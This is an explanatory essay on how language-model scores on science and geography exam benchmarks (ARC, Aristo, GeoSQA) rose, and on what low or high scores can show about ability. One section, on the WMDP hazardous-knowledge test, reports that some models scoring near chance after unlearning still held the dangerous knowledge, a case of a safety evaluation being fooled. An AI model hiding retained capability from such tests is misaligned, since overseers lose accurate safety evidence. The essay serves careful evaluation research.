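Scores on the ARC Challenge Set rose from about chance in early 2018 to 42% later that year, 64% in 2019 and about 95% for some small language models in 2026. Better training explains most of the early rise. Later, a change in how researchers presented the questions raised most models' scores by about 20 points or more. GeoSQA has proved harder. The best of eight small and mid-sized set-ups tested in 2026 scored 63%.

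### From 25% to 42% in 2018

Zhang and colleagues' system, designed to combine facts from several sentences, scored 31.70%. It extracts triples of subject, relation and object from the statement and from the 20 best-matching sentences in the ARC Corpus, then links triples that share a term. For the mineral question, these links lead from "luster" to "brightness" and then to "look". A network trained on ARC's questions then compares the linked facts with the statement.

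They also examined 100 Challenge questions to see what held the system back. For more than half, even a person could not have found the answer in the retrieved sentences alone. In another 12%, the extraction had lost key information, and 21% needed very complex reasoning. The method could learn to answer the remaining 15%. Answering all of those correctly and guessing on the rest would score 15 + 85/4 = 36.25%, which they took as the method's approximate ceiling.

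Sun, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension with General Reading Strategies*, passed that figure within months, scoring the 42.3% that Musa and colleagues cited as the best result so far. They took GPT, a network that OpenAI had pretrained on a large collection of books, and trained it first on RACE, the English reading questions with four options each, and then on ARC's training questions. To score each option, GPT took as input the question, the option and 50 retrieved sentences.

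Sun and colleagues added three techniques modelled on human study habits. "Highlighting" adds a learned marker to each content word of the retrieved text that also occurs in the question or the option. "Self-assessment" uses about 119,000 practice questions, which a program made by cutting phrases out of RACE passages. The cut phrases serve as the right answer, and altered versions of them serve as distractors. "Back and forth reading" averages the outputs of two models that receive the texts in opposite orders.

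They also trained GPT without RACE, which shows what each step added. The last column pools the scores on the two sets with the formula used earlier for DGEM.

| Training of GPT | Easy (%) | Challenge (%) | All test questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC only | 54.0 | 30.3 | 46.2 |
| ARC only, with highlighting | 61.9 | 35.0 | 53.0 |
| RACE, then ARC | 57.0 | 38.2 | 50.8 |
| RACE, then ARC, with highlighting and practice questions | 66.6 | 40.7 | 58.0 |
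| The same, two models with opposite reading orders | 68.9 | 42.3 | 60.1 |

Pretraining on books and then training on ARC was not enough to raise the overall score. GPT trained this way scored 46.2% on all the test questions, slightly below the 48.4% of DGEM, the entailment model without that pretraining. GPT scored 3 points higher than DGEM on the Challenge questions but 5 points lower on the Easy questions.

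RACE and highlighting seem to have helped in different ways. RACE added 7.9 points on the Challenge Set and 3.0 on the Easy Set, while highlighting on its own added 4.7 points on the Challenge Set and 7.9 on the Easy Set. Highlighting marks the words the texts share, which is much the same information a search engine uses, so it makes sense that it helped more on the Easy Set, where word matching can solve the questions. Word matching is a less likely explanation for the RACE gain, which was larger on the Challenge Set, where the questions were chosen because word matching fails on them.

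The 36.25% ceiling was therefore a limit of one method. GPT may have learned some of the missing facts in pretraining or found them in the additional sentences it read.

### An entailment model that did better

The entailment approach also improved. Trivedi and colleagues built a system called Multee around ESIM, one of the networks that scored near chance on GeoSQA. They trained ESIM on SNLI and MultiNLI, as others had, and then trained the whole system on multiple-choice questions.

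Multee uses ESIM for two jobs. First, it estimates how far each retrieved sentence supports the statement, which gives sentence i a weight α<sub>i</sub>. Second, it takes the vector h<sub>i</sub> that ESIM computes for each sentence just before the final judgment, and adds these vectors up:

y = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub>h<sub>i</sub>.

The system evaluates a weighted combination of the sentences instead of each sentence separately. Two sentences that each supply half of the answer can now jointly support it, and a misleading sentence has little effect if its weight is low. The system makes a similar combination at an earlier layer, where ESIM aligns the words of the two texts.

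Trivedi and colleagues tested Multee on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by online workers. It scored 54.8% with word vectors from a pretrained language model and 55.8% with simpler vectors that are fixed for each word, so it did not depend on large-scale pretraining. ESIM scored only 42.6% to 47.6% with the best-sentence rule or the joined-premise rule. When they removed parts of the system, they found that training on SNLI and MultiNLI was particularly helpful on OpenBookQA.

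Multee later became part of Aristo, where it scored 37.4% on the ARC Challenge Set, 10 points more than DGEM. Training on an entailment benchmark can therefore help a model on science exams, but the model also seems to need some training on exam-style questions and a better way of combining sentences.

### Aristo

In 2019 Clark and colleagues reported that Aristo had scored 91.6% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams from New York's Grade 8 science exam. The best system in a 2016 contest on eighth-grade science scored 59.3%.

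Aristo combines eight solvers, including the old search and word-association programs. The two strongest are AristoBERT and AristoRoBERTa. For each option, the network reads up to ten retrieved sentences, the question and the option, and returns a score s. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log [ exp(s<sub>c</sub>) / Σ<sub>b</sub> exp(s<sub>b</sub>) ],

where c is the correct option and b runs over all the options.

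Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network gives luster, the correct answer, a score of 1, mass 0.5, weight 0 and hardness 2. The formula turns these into probabilities of 0.21, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.58. The next training step raises luster's score in proportion to 1 − 0.21 = 0.79 and lowers each wrong option's score in proportion to its probability, so most of the reduction falls on hardness, the most tempting distractor. Training an entailment model on single pairs does not adjust the options against each other in this way.

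Clark and colleagues trained AristoBERT first on RACE's 87,866 training questions and then on about 9,000 science questions: 4,957 from OpenBookQA, 3,370 from ARC and 665 from New York's high-school biology exams. For AristoRoBERTa, they replaced BERT with RoBERTa, which had been trained on much more text, and combined a version trained on RACE with one trained without it. A simple statistical model then weighed the confidence scores of all the solvers.

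| Solver | ARC Easy (%) | ARC Challenge (%) | All ARC test questions (%) | Grade 8 exam (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multee | 64.69 | 37.36 | 55.7 | 68.91 |
| AristoBERT | 81.78 | 57.59 | 73.8 | 86.55 |
| AristoRoBERTa | 82.88 | 64.59 | 76.8 | 88.24 |
| Aristo, all solvers | 86.99 | 64.33 | 79.5 | 91.60 |

Adding the other solvers to AristoRoBERTa raised its Easy score by 4 points and left its Challenge score about the same. This is to be expected, given how the Challenge Set was selected.

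Better search can't explain Aristo's Challenge score, because AristoBERT used sentences found by the IR solver. This appears to be the same solver that helped define the Challenge Set by getting its questions wrong, since its Easy score is 74.48% in both papers. AristoBERT used ten sentences, though, where the IR solver relied on one. The rest of the improvement must have come from better use of the sentences or from information learned in pretraining, and Clark and colleagues say it is hard to interpret how the network uses the retrieved text.

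Aristo answered 109 of the 119 Grade 8 questions correctly, a score of 91.6% with a margin of error of about 5 points. On the same questions, the search solver scored 66.6% and the word-association solver 69.1%. New York counts 65% on the whole exam as meeting its standards and more than 85% as meeting them with distinction. If those marks applied to this subset, both word-matching programs would have met the standards, so only Aristo's margin over them is informative.

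Clark and colleagues ran Aristo on the 2017 to 2019 exams, which were not in their datasets, to check that they had not tuned it to their own collection. It scored 93.3% on Grade 8 and 92.9% on Grade 4, slightly higher than its earlier scores.

In a second check, the researchers gave each question four extra distractors. From the correct answers to other questions, they took the four that AristoRoBERTa was most likely to choose by mistake. The score fell by more than 40 points. The comparison is unfair, as the researchers note, because they selected the distractors to fool this model. After further training on such questions, a single version of AristoRoBERTa scored 59.5% with eight options, compared with 69.1% with four.

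About half of that 10-point fall is expected, because a guess is less likely to be right with eight options than with four. If we crudely assume that the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, scoring 69.1% with four options means knowing about 59%. The same knowledge would earn about 64% with eight options. The remaining 4 or 5 points reflect a real weakness, and some of the errors are strange. When asked what we call the condition of the air outdoors at a certain time of day, the model chose "weather" from the original four options but "gradient" from the eight.

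### Which change made the difference?

Transfer from a reading benchmark worked for Aristo. The BERT models that failed on GeoSQA also had large-scale pretraining, but they had no training on multiple-choice questions or on geography. Several comparisons on the ARC Challenge Set help to separate the effects of pretraining, multiple-choice training and subject training.

| What changed | Before (%) | After (%) |
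|---|---|---|
| Added RACE before ARC training (GPT) | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| Added about 9,000 science questions after RACE (XLM-R) | 45.9 | 51.2 |
| Replaced BERT with RoBERTa (Aristo) | 57.6 | 64.6 |

Each change raised scores by 5 to 8 points. The XLM-R figures, from the *EXAMS* study described earlier, are the most informative because that model scored 45.9% before it was fine-tuned on any science questions. Training on the target questions therefore helps but isn't necessary. Pretraining is not sufficient, since GPT scored only 30.3% when it was trained on ARC without RACE or highlighting.

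The last comparison is slightly imprecise, because Clark and colleagues combined four versions of BERT but only two of RoBERTa. None of the three comparisons was run on GeoSQA, so they show only what could have helped there.

It remains unclear why RACE is so useful. Its exam format may help, and so may the difficulty of its questions. Sun and colleagues report that 87% of its correct answers do not appear word for word in the passage, so a model could rarely answer just by selecting a span of text.

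A fairly small experiment could test whether training on RACE helps on ARC because of RACE's content or its multiple-choice format. Researchers would turn each RACE option into a statement, then train one copy of a network to label each statement separately as supported or not and a second copy to rank each question's options against each other. If both copies did equally well on ARC, the content would explain the gain, and if the second did much better, the format would.

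### Showing a model all the options

By the early 2020s, researchers mostly gave exam questions to large general-purpose language models without first training them on the exam. Two methods were common. In separate scoring, the program attaches one option at a time to the question, without the other options, and computes the probability the model assigns to that text, often with a correction for length. In the other method, the program lists all the options with letters, and the model picks a letter.

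*In Case You Missed It* (Borchmann, 2024) compares the two methods on the ARC Challenge Set. The paper tries to reproduce the published scores of twelve models, and the table shows six of those models.

| Model | Options scored separately (%) | Options shown together (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 65B | 55.6 | 70.2 | 14.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 57.4 | 79.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 64.2 | 91.3 | 27.1 |
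| Mistral 7B | 54.1 | 74.6 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.8 | 90.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 47.3 | 86.6 | 39.3 |

Borchmann describes the improvement as up to 35%, which must mean percentage points. In the main example, Llama 3.1 70B rises from 64% to 93%, a gain of 29 points but 45% in relative terms. Qwen 14B gained more than 35 points. The scoring method also changes the ranking. Qwen 14B is last of these six models when the options are scored separately, but ahead of Llama 2 70B when they are shown together.

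Some questions make little sense without their options. One asks which item most likely has the greatest mass, and "puppy" is right if the others are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if one is a horse. Borchmann had a language model sort the questions, and it put 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set in this group. That difference helps explain why showing the options shrank the gap between the two sets up to sixfold.

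However, comparison questions can't account for the whole effect. If a model went from guessing to perfect on 31% of the questions, it would gain 0.31 × 75, or about 23 points, and several models gained more than that. Seeing the options must help on other questions too. The options show what kind of answer is expected, and a model can rule some of them out. It can also use giveaways in the options, a drawback that Borchmann acknowledges but considers minor.

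The change of method makes progress look faster than it was. Meta published scores of 57.4% for its Llama 2 70B model and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a rise of 35.5 points. Borchmann's reruns indicate that the first score came from scoring each option separately and the second from showing the options together. When both models were tested the same way, the newer one was better by 7 points with separate scoring or 12 points with the options shown together, so most of the apparent rise came from asking the questions differently.

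Aristo's networks read one option at a time, as the 2018 models did, yet they reached 64% because they were trained to give the right option the highest score. Reading the options separately therefore does not by itself explain why the 2018 models failed. Showing the options together matters most for a model without such training.

By 2026 the Challenge Set had become easy even for small models. In *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*, Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) had sixteen models write out their answers. When prompted to reason first, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 95.4% and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 95.1%. GPT-5 nano, a small commercial model, scored 95.1% without that prompt. The differences between these scores are within the margin of error, and each of the three models missed only 50 to 60 questions.

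But a recent model can still score near chance. Minerva-7B, an Italian model from 2024, got 26.2% without the reasoning prompt and 25.4% with it. Such a low score may partly reflect trouble with the answer format. Another Italian model, LLaMAntino-3-ANITA-8B, went from 45.7% to 75.4% when Sassella and colleagues changed the prompt and how they extracted its answers. Researchers also still use ARC to test very small models, such as the 0.14-billion-parameter model that Luo, Ullah and colleagues (2026) introduced in *MIRA*.

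### GeoSQA in 2026

*GeoBenchLLM* (Ferreira Rodrigues, Radouane and colleagues, 2026) includes GeoSQA in a larger collection of geography tasks. The researchers tested models on 838 GeoSQA questions and 1,600 questions from GKMC, another Gaokao-based set, whose scenarios come without diagrams. They used Google Translate to put both sets into English. In the table, "thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

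| Model | Thinking | GeoSQA (%) | GKMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | No | 21 | 28 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Yes | 37 | 50 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | No | 38 | 59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Yes | 50 | 59 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 55 | 77 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 63 | 82 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Limited | 53 | 73 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Limited | 57 | 79 |

All but one of the GeoSQA scores are far above the 25% expected from guessing. The smallest model scored 21%, about 2.7 standard errors below that level, perhaps because some of its replies did not name an option in a usable form.

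These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2019. Huang and colleagues used the Chinese originals, apparently more than these 838 questions, and their models had to work with sentences from a search engine. Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues wanted to measure the models' own knowledge. Machine translation can also obscure a technical term or garble the description of a map, so the models might do better in Chinese. Still, such differences are unlikely to explain a rise as large as 25% to 63%.

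Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's GeoSQA score by 8 points and the two smaller models' scores by 12 and 16. Since thinking adds no new facts to a model, part of the difficulty must lie in working through the scenario. Scores without thinking also rose with model size, from 21% for the smallest Qwen model to 55% for the largest.

GeoSQA is still much harder for these models than ARC. Qwen3-8B gets about 95% on the Challenge Set, 82% on GKMC and 63% on GeoSQA. Every model in the table scored lower on GeoSQA than on GKMC, and the gap was usually about 20 points for the stronger models. The written descriptions of diagrams are a likely cause, because a model has to reconstruct a map or chart from sentences to use them, but the two sets may also differ in other ways. The models tested are far from the strongest of 2026, and Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues expect a larger model with full thinking to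 do much better.

### Could the models have seen the questions before?

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, could also explain the rise. ARC has been public since 2018 and GeoSQA since 2019, and New York posts its old exams online. Any training set that covers a large part of the web may include some of these questions along with their answers.

This explanation is weak for the first part of the rise. GPT learned from books, and BERT from books and Wikipedia, which are unlikely to contain many grade-school exam questions. These two networks account for the Challenge scores of 42% and 58%. RoBERTa's larger training text included web pages, so contamination could have contributed to the further 7 points in Aristo.

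The cause of higher scores is harder to judge for models from the 2020s, but some evidence counts against simple memorization. In Borchmann's comparison, Llama 2 70B gained 22 points when the prompt included all the options. Memorizing the printed questions with their answer letters could explain that gain, but Balepur and colleagues tested the same model with the options left blank and found no clear sign that it had memorized the letters.

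Sassella and colleagues also tested their models on a machine translation of the Challenge Set into Italian, which breaks any word-for-word match with the training data. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 95.1% to 93.5% and gpt-oss-20b's from 95.4% to 92.7%. A model that only recognized the English wording would probably have lost more. However, a model that had learned the content of a question and its answer could still carry that over into another language.

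Ferreira Rodrigues and colleagues report no contamination test for GeoSQA, so there is little evidence about whether the models saw its questions in training. Qwen3-8B beat GPT-OSS-120B on both geography sets, although it is about fifteen times smaller. Qwen comes from a Chinese company, and its training data may well include more Chinese exam material. That material could include these very questions, or only lessons from the same curriculum, which would be ordinary learning. A simpler explanation is that GPT-OSS was allowed only limited thinking, since Qwen3-8B without thinking scored 2 points below GPT-OSS-120B on each set.

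Running the models on the Chinese originals would help show whether they had memorized GeoSQA. If a model had memorized the questions in Chinese, translating them should lower its score more than translating similar questions written after its training ended.

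## What can a low or a high score establish about ability?

GeoSQA scores alone do not establish whether a model can reason about geography. A reader would need assumptions about the test to conclude in 2019, from scores of about 25%, that language models could not, or to conclude in 2026, from Qwen3-8B's 63%, that even a small model now can.

### From a score to an ability

The argument starts from "this model scored s on test T" and ends with "this model has ability A" or "this model lacks ability A". It works only if four things are true:

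1. The questions in T are a fair sample of the tasks that call for A.
2. The procedure, including the prompt, any search step and the answer format, lets a model that has A show it.
3. Nothing other than A, such as a shortcut or a memorized answer, produces the score.
4. The model would score about the same on new questions of the same kind.

A low score can mislead mainly because the test procedure may have failed to detect an ability the model had, and a high score mainly because the model may have relied on shortcuts or memorized answers.

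In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, argued that when no independent measure can settle who has the attribute, testers must predict how the scores should relate to other things and then check those predictions. For instance, if a test measures scientific reasoning, a model's score should drop when testers hide the question, stay the same when they shuffle the options, and be similar on next year's exam.

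How far a score should change anyone's mind depends on two probabilities:

odds of A after the score = odds of A before × P(s | A) / P(s | not A).

P(s | A) is the probability that a model with the ability would get score s, and P(s | not A) is the same probability for a model without it. As an invented example, suppose that the odds are even at first and that a model without the ability scores near chance 95% of the time. If the test procedure often hides the ability, so that a model with it also scores near chance 60% of the time, then P(s | A) / P(s | not A) is 0.63, and a near-chance score lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 50% to 39%. If a model with the ability scores near chance only 5% of the time, the same score lowers that probability to 5%. A near-chance score can therefore be weak evidence that a model lacks the ability on one test and strong evidence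 on another.

### Near-chance scores and the procedure behind them

The exam programs of 2018 and 2019 had to find useful text, judge or read it correctly, and turn the result into a choice of option. Call the success rates of these steps r, a and m. If the steps succeed independently and the program guesses whenever one of them fails, its expected score on questions with k options is

score = 1/k + (1 − 1/k) × r × a × m.

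With four options, a program that finds useful text for 3% of the questions and performs every other step perfectly would score 27.25%, which is near chance on the ARC Challenge Set. A program with a perfect search and a model that reads correctly 3% of the time would get the same score. The score depends only on the product of the three rates, so researchers who want to know which step failed have to examine the steps separately. Zhang and colleagues did this by checking the sentences retrieved for their own ARC system, and they traced much of the failure, though not all of it, to the search.

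Current models can also lose many points because of the software used to run them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions (despite its name, it is unrelated to AI2's science questions). People could solve every game, but R&D World reports that all the leading models tested at its launch scored below 1%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later scored 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. MindStudio, a software company, reports that the same model scored 62.7% with the standard software. Scores depend on how few actions a player needs, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Astra matched and surpassed people on that measure.

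If the 62.7% is right, about 37 points of Astra's score depended on whether it could keep its own notes. Anyone who knew only the lower figure would have underestimated the model. But even with the standard software, Astra scored far above the launch scores, so the older models probably scored low because they lacked some ability.

Researchers can easily read too much into a low score. Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues (2024), in *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams*, gave twelve models questions from a Spanish university's entrance course. Claude 3 Opus, the best of them, passed every subject except Advanced Mathematics. The researchers took this as a sign that even the most advanced models lacked true reasoning. But that subject had only 24 questions, and the prompt told the models to answer with only the letter of the right option.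 Few people could pass a mathematics exam without writing out any working. Letting Qwen3-8B write out its reasoning added 8 points on GeoSQA, so the instruction may well have lowered the models' mathematics scores.

### Choosing between research proposals

Near-chance scores are also central to a current debate about whether AI systems can judge research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No answer key existed, so they built one from the preferences of ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field.

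A program built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions about research needs. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on their own, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, when a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, researchers outside the discussion agreed with it 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

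The nineteen models scored between about 41% and 60%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error around 50% is about 10 points, so only Claude Fable 5, the best model, was arguably above chance. Even that is doubtful from its total score alone, because the best of nineteen models guessing at random would average almost 60%. There is better evidence in how Fable 5's score rose as it did more reasoning, from 48% to 60%, and from 46% to 58% in a harder version where it scored each proposal separately. Both versions used the same pairs, so the second rise only partly confirms the first.

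Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 of the 92 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. To end up with 60% overall, it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, and random guessing does that badly less than 2% of the time. This is probably because the researchers were instructed not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, while the models, given the same instructions, often judged by that anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models gained 17 points on these 18 pairs. Eighteen pairs are very few, but the result suggests that a score near chance can average fairly good judgment on one kind of item with a consistent mistake on another.

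These results are good evidence that the nineteen models predict those researchers' preferences poorly in this set-up, but weaker evidence that the models judge research poorly. The researchers could talk to a colleague before scoring, while the models worked alone. The researchers also disagreed for reasons that careful reading would not remove. In Baig and colleagues' analysis of the discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. The filtering removed many such cases, but the remaining labels are still opinions, and nobody has yet run the proposed experiments to see who was right.

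Other benchmarks define "research taste" differently and get different results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model plans experiments, with the model designing them and interpreting the results while a fixed coding agent carries them out. On eight AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models did badly, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked superhuman taste, though they suspected that citations are a flawed measure of it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models fell well short of the research communities,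 but this comparison counts an excellent idea as a failure if nobody pursued it.

A company's claim that its model has better research taste than experts and a critic's claim that models judge research no better than chance could both be true, because they would be about different constructs. Planning experiments towards a fixed goal, where success can be measured with a number, may be a different skill from judging which goals are worth pursuing.

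### Near-chance scores as evidence of safety

Developers usually want their models to score high, but on tests of hazardous knowledge they hope for a low score. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known of these tests, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Researchers use it to evaluate unlearning, which is further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If the score falls to about 25% while scores on ordinary subjects change little, they may present the result as evidence that the method worked.

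Concluding from a near-chance score that a model lacks knowledge assumes that a model with the knowledge would have shown it on the test. This assumption has sometimes been false, since researchers have found that some models that scored near chance after unlearning still had the knowledge.

The risk of error is also higher here than on an exam. Nobody trained the GeoSQA models to do badly on geography questions, but people often choose an unlearning method because it lowers scores on questions like these. A method can lower scores by removing the knowledge or by making the model worse at showing it. In terms of the odds formula, selecting methods by their low scores raises P(s | A), so a low score is less informative. A score well below 25% would be a warning sign, not further reassurance, because ignorance alone does not produce one.

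A misleadingly low score does more harm in some subjects than in others. If people wrongly conclude from a test that a model can't do geography, someone loses a useful tool for a while. If they wrongly conclude that it lacks dangerous knowledge, they may release it with fewer safeguards. A single near-chance score on multiple-choice questions is therefore too little evidence for a safety claim, which requires that testers try hard to bring out the knowledge in several ways.

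### High scores on new questions

The most direct check on a high score is to ask new questions. If memorized answers produced the score, it should fall.

A good replication changes only the novelty of the questions. Hugh Zhang, Jeff Da and colleagues (2024) came close in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, which tested models on GSM8K, a public set of arithmetic word problems on which many models scored highly. They had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems matched to the old ones on features such as the number of steps in the solution. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. But many models, including the strongest, dropped very little,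 and even the models that dropped most could solve many of the new problems.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,003 private questions from exams held between 2009 and 2022, whose answers the university does not normally release. For comparison, they also tested the models on 2,822 public MMLU questions on similar subjects. The table shows seven of the models, with scores rescaled so that guessing earns 0 and answering every question correctly earns 100.

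| Model | Private exam questions, in English | Public MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 79 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 78 | 78 |
| Llama 3 70B | 65 | 67 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 46 | 39 |
| Gemma 7B | 41 | 23 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 13 |

If the models had earned much of their MMLU scores by recalling memorized answers, they should have done worse on the private questions. Nine of the twelve did better on them and one did equally well, but the private exam may be easier. Sánchez Salido and colleagues also say indirect contamination is possible, since exams repeat questions in slightly different forms. They found a few exam papers online on which someone had highlighted the right answers with a pen.

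The two sets of scores correlate at 0.98, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues take to suggest that contamination affects all models about equally. A correlation this high is strong evidence of how the models rank, but little evidence of how good any of them is. Even a correlation of 1 means only that the scores lie on a rising straight line when plotted against each other. If every model gained 10 points from memorization, the correlation would not change. In this table, the two scores differ by 19 points for Llama 2 and by 1 point for Claude 3 Opus, despite the high correlation.

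A third design uses questions written after the models' release. The Gaokao, the source of many GeoSQA questions, suits this well because its writers work in a sealed location for two months. In *GAOKAO-Eval*, Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested models released before 6 June on that year's exam. Fifty-four teachers graded the written answers without knowing that a machine had produced them.

Lei and colleagues wanted to know more than whether the models got good marks. When a pupil scores 90% on a well-designed exam, a teacher can assume that the pupil will get most of the easy questions right. The Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, expresses this as

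P(right answer) = e<sup>θ − b</sup> / (1 + e<sup>θ − b</sup>),

where θ is the pupil's ability and b the question's difficulty. A pupil with θ = 1 has an 88% chance on an easy question with b = −1, a 50% chance on one with b = 1, and a 12% chance on a hard one with b = 3. The language models didn't follow this curve. Their scores depended only weakly on difficulty and varied widely between questions of similar difficulty. The fit had an R² of −0.23. A perfect fit would give 1, and always predicting the average score would give 0, so the curve did worse than ignoring difficulty altogether.

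Lei and colleagues concluded that high scores do not show human-like ability even when leakage is impossible. The models could answer many of the questions, but a total score supports fewer predictions about a model than about a pupil. Part of the mismatch between the models' results and the questions' rated difficulty could come from the ratings, which relied on language models' judgments as well as people's, although they agreed closely with experts' ratings. The mismatch also shrank when Lei and colleagues measured difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's o1 needed for a question. Models may have their own order of difficulty, which differs from people's.

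Later replications have found the same mixture of some memorization and much real skill. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems came out. It found strong signs that models had already seen the problems of one well-known 2024 competition, but the best models also did impressively on harder problems from 2025. *TasteVal* guards against contamination by not releasing its tasks at all. Contamination is therefore a reason to distrust the exact score on an old public test, particularly when comparing models with similar scores, but it has rarely explained most of a strong model's score.

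### Practice on the test's format

Developers can also train a model for a test without using its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. A developer who knows that buyers look at MMLU scores might include many other multiple-choice exam questions in the training data. This is like giving pupils practice papers, and it isn't cheating in the way that training on MMLU's own questions would be. But it makes comparisons unfair if only some of the models were trained this way.

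Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared several dozen models, accounting for how much computing their pretraining had used. At equal computing, models released after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 17 points higher on GSM8K than older ones, which could have meant that developers had learned to get more ability out of the same resources. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data before testing it. For MMLU, the data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions, including those of RACE, which had already proved very useful for ARC. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap nearly disappeared.

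The ranking of two models can therefore depend on which of them was trained on the task. On ARC, the order of two models can also reverse depending on whether the options are scored separately or shown together. Giving every model the same training on the task removes the unfairness of unequal training, but it also changes what the test measures. The ranking then shows which model can learn the task better with a little help, which a researcher needs to know when asking whether models are becoming more capable for a given amount of computing. Someone choosing a product may care more about the ranking without this training, because it shows which model is more useful as it stands.

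GeoSQA's five trained models had no such practice, so comparing them with a model trained on RACE would not separate general ability from familiarity.

### How far to trust benchmarks in general

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the critics' case. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and checked how well each paper connected its test to the ability it claimed to measure. They found vague or disputed definitions, questions chosen because they were easy to obtain, and scoring rules that didn't match the papers' claims. Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests to compare models. On this view, a result reported as evidence about "reasoning" often shows only how models performed on one set of questions.

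A defender of benchmarks can accept all that and still point out that scores predict one another well. If tests mostly measured their own quirks, a model's score on one should be a poor guide to its score on another. The 0.98 correlation between scores on a private Spanish exam and MMLU is hard to reconcile with that, as is the strong models' success on GSM1k. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a subset of MMLU questions and a very simple prompt, yet their scores had a 0.99 correlation with those that developers had published using various other methods. On this view, a badly validated benchmark that always agrees with other benchmarks is probably still measuring ability.

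Much of the disagreement goes away once the claim is specific. Agreement between tests supports claims about how models rank, such as that GPT-4o answers exam questions better than Llama 2 7B, though tests agree more easily when models differ as much as those two do. The critics have a stronger case against claims about level, such as that a model reasons as well as a graduate or can do an employee's job, because a correlation between tests doesn't show what score would meet that standard.

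Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The index may well rank models correctly, but a top score does not show that a model can replace a member of Epoch's staff.

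Different tests can also rank models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were among the strongest models on general tests of working independently when Baig and colleagues tested them, but both scored near chance on *TASTE*. Exam questions resemble one another, so correlations among exam scores provide little evidence about performance on quite different tasks. Before relying on a benchmark for a new purpose, it is worth checking whether its scores have predicted performance on that kind of task.

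### What a capability claim should report

A useful claim includes enough information for readers to check the four assumptions. The table applies this to one GeoSQA score from 2019, which BERT trained on XNLI got with the scenario and the textbooks.

| What to report | The GeoSQA example |
|---|---|
| The model and its training | BERT, fine-tuned on Chinese entailment pairs, with no training on geography or on exam questions |
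| The questions | Four-option questions from a collection of 4,110, based on the Gaokao and mock exams, with diagrams described in words; Huang and colleagues don't state how many they scored |
| The procedure | Six retrieved sentences per option, joined to the scenario as one premise |
| The score, the baseline and the margin | 24.97%, against 25% for guessing, with a margin of 1.3 points if all 4,110 questions count |
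| The number of attempts | One of 24 published scores, which run from 23.01% to 26.22% |
| The model's score on its source benchmark | Not reported |

The last row helps distinguish failed transfer from failed training. If this copy of BERT had also done badly on XNLI's own Chinese test, its low GeoSQA score would not be evidence about transfer.

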